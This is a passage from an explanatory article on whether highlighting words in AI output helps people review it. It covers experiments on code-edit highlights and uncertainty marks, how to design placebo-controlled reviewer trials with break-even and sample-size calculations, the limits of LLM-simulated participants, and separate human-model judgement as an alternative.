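To predict the edits, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code in advance, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. These highlights closely resemble the best-case highlights for translators. Highlighting by low probability marked 205 characters of code, and highlighting by predicted edits marked 203.

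Thirty programmers from one technology company then completed three short Python tasks, with a ten-minute limit for each. They started from flawed code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each person did one task without highlights and one with each kind of highlight.

| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
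| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when predicted edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, since 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with low-probability tokens highlighted, compared with 44% with predicted edits highlighted.

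The researchers also made a comparison much like projection. They checked how often people changed the same tokens when no one had highlighted them.

| Tokens | Changed when highlighted | Changed without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 26.1% | 23.2% |
| Predicted edits | 64.7% | 46.5% |

Without highlights, programmers changed 20.7% of all tokens, and low-probability tokens were hardly more likely than average to need changing. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference, but highlighting predicted edits raised the share of those tokens that programmers changed by 18 percentage points, so colour alone did not make these programmers edit. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a highlight must mark a change the programmer would plausibly consider.

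One task shows why probability was a poor guide. The code converted numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The predicted-edit method highlighted only this "0". The probability method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several valid ways. New variable names have the same problem, because many names would work equally well.

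Neither method could mark another fault in the code, because the necessary lines were missing. Some participants in every condition submitted code that passed the tests but failed in this special case. With predicted edits, three of nine made this mistake, compared with two of eleven without highlights, and they submitted their code sooner on average (6.84 minutes against 7.53). These numbers are too small to show over-reliance, but several programmers said in interviews that they assumed unmarked code was correct.

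Predicted edits are also harder to obtain outside an experiment. The researchers had people correct the same code that participants would later see, whereas a real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on the changes that users of coding tools already make. Such a model would learn to find the errors people notice, so it might miss those they usually overlook. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) studies whether models can give each part of their code a reliable probability of being correct, which would show more directly what needs checking.

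Another approach is to show what the model might have written instead. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a code editor extension that highlights uncertain tokens in shades of red, offers alternatives and explains how each would change the program. The alternatives address a complaint from programmers in the earlier experiment, who said they couldn't tell from a highlight alone whether to delete a word, change it or add something. The extension also takes into account whether an alternative would change the code's meaning, which should reduce marks on harmless choices such as variable names.

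### When signs of doubt increase agreement

Deciding whether to accept an AI's answer is more like a moderator's job than editing is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could also follow links and search the web. A quarter of the participants saw the model's uncertain words in red. To calculate a word's uncertainty, the software averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, converted the average back to a probability, and subtracted that from one. A word with two tokens, of probability 0.9 and 0.4, would have an uncertainty of 0.4.

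The marks made people less sceptical. The estimates below compare people who saw the marks with people who saw the same answers without any sign of uncertainty.

| Measure | No highlights | Uncertain words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model overall | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 64.8% |

People agreed more with both right and wrong answers, by about six percentage points each, so accuracy did not change significantly. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, did not increase agreement or improve accuracy.

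The researchers did not establish why marking uncertain words led to more agreement. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of an answer look certain. Language models often make false statements with high confidence, so a false statement can have hardly any red in it. A reviewer who learns to look for errors only in the red words would be more likely to accept it.

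## How to test whether highlights lead to correct decisions

A team can test whether highlights help by running a trial with its own reviewers. The team randomly assigns each reviewer to one of five conditions: text only, verdict only, highlights only, verdict with highlights, or verdict with placebo highlights, which mark randomly chosen words. Everyone judges texts from the same set, and the software records each decision and how long it took.

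| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Verdict only against text only | The effect of the verdict |
| Highlights only against text only | Whether marked words help someone who has no verdict to follow |
| Verdict with placebo highlights against verdict only | The effect of having any marks at all |
| Verdict with highlights against verdict with placebo highlights | The effect of marking these words rather than others |
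| Verdict with highlights against verdict only | The total effect of adding highlights |

The total effect of highlights is the placebo effect plus the effect of the choice of words. The team can decide from the total whether to use highlights, but it also needs to know the size of each part, because computing word scores is a waste if random marks work just as well.

The highlights-only condition is most informative when each label has its own highlight colour. If people who see only the highlights do about as well as people who see only the verdict, they may be inferring the verdict from the colours.

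Placebo highlights should mark as many words as the real ones, in the same colours, as Lai and Tan's random heatmaps did. Purely random selection will often mark words like "the" or "of", and reviewers may realise that the highlights are meaningless. Random words similar in length and type to those in the real highlights make a more convincing placebo. Each reviewer should stay in one condition, because someone who has seen real highlights may recognise fake ones.

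### Texts, verdicts and reviewers

The team needs to know the correct label of every text. For fake reviews or authorship, the label can be a matter of fact. For moderation, several experienced moderators can label the texts by applying the written rules without seeing the model's verdict. Texts they can't agree on belong in a separate set, since there is no correct label to score reviewers' decisions against. The test should use the classifier's own verdicts, without planted mistakes.

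A test must report results separately for the classifier's right and wrong verdicts, since highlights can improve reviewers' decisions on one and worsen them on the other. Researchers don't always measure both. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance (accepting wrong verdicts) but only 8 that measured under-reliance (rejecting right ones). Splitting the results by correct label as well shows whether reviewers are mistakenly removing harmless posts or leaving harmful ones up.

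Because wrong verdicts may be rare, researchers may be tempted to include more of them than reviewers would normally see. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen did this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), where people judged whether an image classifier's labels were right. They chose 50 images for each combination of difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and label (right or wrong). To estimate accuracy on the full collection, they weighted each group by how common such images are. Among photographs of dogs, for example, 71% were easy images with correct labels.

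Reviewers who find that half of the verdicts are wrong will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. Weighting corrects the average but not this change in behaviour, so the main trial should have a realistic error rate.

The test set should also have a planned share of close cases, which the team can include without changing the error rate. If the model is right 85% of the time, a set of 100 texts might contain 20 close cases, 8 of them with wrong verdicts, and 80 clear cases, 7 of them with wrong verdicts.

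Time per item matters because highlights can raise accuracy but slow reviewers so much that they make fewer correct decisions per hour. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, and their accuracy barely changed. Suppose highlights raise accuracy from 81.6% to 85.3% but slow reviewers from 20 to 22 seconds per text. Correct decisions per hour then fall from 147 to about 140.

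The reviewers should be people who do the job or have the same training, and they should work through a queue like the usual one. They also need time to get used to the display before the team starts recording results. A realistic trial for moderators should not show them the correct answer after every decision, as Shu and colleagues did with volunteers in the first stage of their study of AI text.

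### When more agreement lowers accuracy

The following figures are invented. Suppose highlights raise the share of right verdicts that reviewers accept from 88% to 95%, but cut the share of wrong verdicts that they reject from 45% to 30%. A reviewer's accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

accuracy = p × (share of right verdicts accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong verdicts rejected)

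Here p is the model's accuracy. If p is 0.85, reviewers without highlights score 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.816.

| Model's accuracy | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| 60% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

The same change in behaviour helps with the better model and harms with the worse one. Highlights gain 7 points on right verdicts and lose 15 points on wrong ones, so they break even when

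0.07 × p = 0.15 × (1 − p)

p = 0.15 / (0.07 + 0.15) = 0.68

Highlights therefore raise accuracy only if the model is right more than about 68% of the time. Even with the better model, reviewers with highlights are barely more accurate than the model alone, which is right 85.0% of the time.

Highlights can also improve decisions on average while making those on close cases worse. In the set with 20 close texts in every 100, the model is right on 60% of the close cases and 91% of the clear ones. If reviewers respond to highlights the same way in both, then for every 1,000 texts, highlights add about 41 correct decisions on the clear cases and lose about 4 on the close ones. That is a net gain of 3.7 percentage points, but the team would do better to leave highlights off the close cases.

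This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong verdict does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 15-point loss counts double and the break-even point rises to 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%.

The visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* are a real example of the trade-off. Participants who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities instead accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. At these rates, explanations lead to more correct decisions than probabilities only if the AI is right more than 72% of the time. The published accuracy with probabilities was 60.5%, which implies that the AI was right on about 60% of the puzzles. Explanations should therefore have led to slightly lower accuracy, though the difference was not significant.

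### How many decisions the trial needs

Wrong verdicts are scarce, so they largely determine the size of the trial. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each condition to detect a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop in rejections from 45% to 30% requires an n of about 160. If 15% of verdicts are wrong, reviewers in each condition must judge about 1,070 texts to produce 160 decisions on wrong verdicts.

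That would be enough if decisions were independent, but one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong verdicts each reviewer sees and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's decisions are. With 15 wrong verdicts per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. Each condition then needs 384 decisions on wrong verdicts, or 26 reviewers who each judge 100 texts.

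Comparing real highlights with placebo ones requires many more reviewers. If random marks account for half of the 15-point drop, the remaining difference is 7.5 points and n rises to about 620, or roughly 100 reviewers per condition after the correction. Few teams have that many moderators. A smaller trial can still be useful if the team reports the range of effects consistent with its data, instead of treating a non-significant difference as no difference.

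The analysis also has to account for texts that are harder than others. Shu and colleagues' statistical model can be adapted by replacing the correct label with whether the verdict is right:

log-odds of a correct decision = condition + verdict right or wrong + (condition × verdict) + place in the session + reviewer + text

The combined term in brackets lets the effect of highlights differ between right and wrong verdicts. The reviewer and text terms account for differences in reviewers' skill and texts' difficulty. Using many texts is safer than collecting many decisions on a few, because one unusual text can distort the result when there are few texts.

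### A placebo-controlled experiment

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo to test whether attributions help people choose the better of two models. The models predicted the price of Airbnb listings from features such as the number of bedrooms. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate.

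In each of ten trials, 796 crowdworkers saw bar charts of feature importances for two models and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One group saw importances from SHAP, and two other groups saw importances from the weights of simple linear models, ridge regression for one group and lasso regression for the other. A fourth group saw random numbers in the same kind of chart. Half of the participants saw models with 19 numerical features, and the other half saw models with eight more features, most of them categorical.

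| Source of importances | 19 features | With eight more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Participants shown random importances scored 60.2%, although random importances should not help them beat the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, even though the instructions told them not to. That strategy gives the right answer in five of the ten trials with 19 features and six of the ten with more features, which is very close to what the participants scored.

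SHAP's 69.5% was 9 points higher than the placebo group's result. Without that group, it would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing. Ridge regression did better than the placebo on one set of features and much worse on the other, so a single dataset could have supported either conclusion. The number of features shown had no clear effect. Differences between the listings had a larger effect than almost anything else the researchers measured.

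Every group in the experiment saw importances, so it can't show whether random ones changed people's choices. A trial of highlights therefore needs both a group that sees only the verdict and a group that sees placebo highlights. The participants were also choosing between models for tabular data, which is a very different task from checking verdicts on texts.

### How much improvement is possible

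Before a full trial, a team can estimate whether reviewers' decisions have much room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each label is given the available information and always makes the best choice.

Highlights can't help an ideal reader, who already uses all the relevant information available. The software computes them from the text and the verdict, so they add no information about the correct label. The verdict doesn't help an ideal reader either if that reader can see everything the model saw. Highlights can help only people who miss relevant information in the text, and at most they can help those people decide as well as an ideal reader would.

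Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the accuracy of an ideal reader minus the best accuracy possible without reading the text.
- The human-complementary value is the accuracy of an ideal reader minus the best accuracy possible using only the decisions people make without the explanation.
- The behavioural value is people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

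Suppose that in the invented trial with the better model, half of the texts are unsafe and an ideal reader would be right 95% of the time. A reader who always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time, so the theoretical value is 45 percentage points. Reviewers who see only the verdict are right 81.6% of the time. If their errors are equally common on safe and unsafe texts, the human-complementary value is 13.4 points. Highlights add 3.7 points, a little over a quarter of the human-complementary value.

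The team needs to show people highlights only to estimate the behavioural value. It can estimate the other two values from labelled texts and a pilot without highlights. If people's decisions already reflect nearly all the information in the text, the team can skip the trial with highlights.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two experiments on text. In Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Adding a real heatmap to the verdict raised accuracy by 10 points, and adding a random one raised it by 7, but the margins of error overlapped. In Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1. Guo and colleagues say the framework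 would have predicted this failure.

The difficult step is estimating how well an ideal reader would do. Every text is different, so a program that memorised the labels would look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts and checking the results on held-out texts, but the estimate then depends on how the texts are grouped. If reviewers have information the classifier lacks, such as the meaning of new slang, the estimate has to include it. A large gap between reviewers and the ideal reader doesn't show that highlights are the way to close it.

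### Can anything replace the trial?

Faithfulness scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency take much less effort than a trial with reviewers, but they measure only how words affect the model. Even a faithful highlight can mislead reviewers. The scores are still useful for choosing which highlights to test in the trial, since an unfaithful highlight gives reviewers wrong information about the model.

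Another common substitute for testing decisions is to check how well highlights match the parts that people mark themselves. In their image experiment, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested three measures of how well heatmaps matched boxes that people had drawn around the object. These measures' correlations with the accuracy of people using the heatmaps were between 0.15 and 0.22 for one heatmap method on everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other three combinations of method and image collection. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object. The correlations cover only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they don't show whether better-placed marks help people notice errors. The result may also differ for text, but it gives no reason to assume that highlights resembling a person's choices will improve decisions.

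Satisfaction ratings can lead designers to choose the wrong display. Shu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the design that helped people most received the least favourable ratings. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. A team should still ask reviewers what they think, because people may ignore a display they dislike, but the answers measure whether reviewers accept the display, not whether it helps them decide correctly.

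Simulated reviewers, language models prompted to act as people, are the most tempting substitute for human reviewers because they can complete the whole trial in minutes. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. The average correlation between the models' and the people's rankings of different explanations was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

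In the study most like a trial of highlights, where people predicted incomes with an AI's help, all 14 models had positive correlations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ranking had only three conditions and half of their possible orders would give a positive correlation. A companion task, classifying short biographies, went badly because the models did so well without help that explanations had little to add. The researchers left it out of their main results and advise extra caution with text classification, which is the task highlights are for. They also gave the models word or feature scores as numbers, so these simulated reviewers couldn't be distracted by a long word in a large coloured box.

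Even a correct ranking would not settle whether to use highlights, because the break-even point depends on how large the gain and the loss are. Simulations estimate these sizes poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that simulated participants could show whether AI feedback changed people's ratings of news headlines, and in which direction, but not reliably by how much.

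Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, measured the errors of LLM simulations on a task in which people read the start of an AI's answer and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulation was off by 22.5 percentage points on average in how often people relied on the answer. It was off by 8.3 points in how much reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics. Assuming no differences would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and the researchers estimate that a repeat of the human study would be off by 3.5. An error of 8 points is larger than the gain on right verdicts in the invented trial. Wang and Hu used fairly old open models, so newer ones may do better.

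Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated trial could therefore easily make highlights look useful when they have no effect on human reviewers.

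The opposite mistake is also possible. In Urban's *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a model had to identify which of five summaries came from a particular program. It picked the same fluent summariser more than 80% of the time, with or without attributions.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulations for planning, for example to find confusing instructions or choose which displays to test on people. Researchers can also have people and the model judge some of the same cases, measure the model's errors there, and use them to correct a larger simulated sample. This can make the estimates more precise for the same money, but it still requires human decisions and helps little if the model predicts those decisions poorly.

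### Keeping the verdict from the reviewer

All the displays so far show people the model's verdict, or hints of it, before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a person and the model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the model's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the model, but the second person is needed only for disagreements.

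The researchers calculated how separate judgement would have worked in ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including the hotel, beer and book reviews. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They then compared it with 16 conditions in which people also saw explanations or other information, such as the AI's accuracy. Separate judgement was clearly better in 11, about equal in 2 and worse in 3.

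All three exceptions came from the hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time. If two such people and a model with 87% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 69% of the time. Workers who saw the model's verdict with a heatmap reached 72.5%. Having people judge separately from the model is therefore a poor choice when they can't do the task without help.

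Its advantage elsewhere came from cases where the first person was wrong and the model was right. People who saw the model's advice switched to its answer in only 34% of these cases, whereas the independent second person agreed with the model in 71%. When the model was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time. This is because people and models tend to find the same cases difficult.

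Overall, separate judgement was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, separate judgement is more accurate on average if the model is right more than 11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9), or about 53%, of the time. The models in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

The method takes more labour because a second person had to decide in 22% of book review cases and 49% of hotel review cases. The researchers did not give the advice method the same extra labour. They also combined decisions that people had already made, so the method still needs to be tested in a working queue.

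A team can run part of that test within a trial of highlights, without collecting extra data. If at least two reviewers in the text-only condition judge each text, the team can combine their decisions with the model's verdicts and compare the accuracy of the combined decisions with that of reviewers who saw highlights. It can also count the disagreements to find out how much extra reviewing time the method would take.
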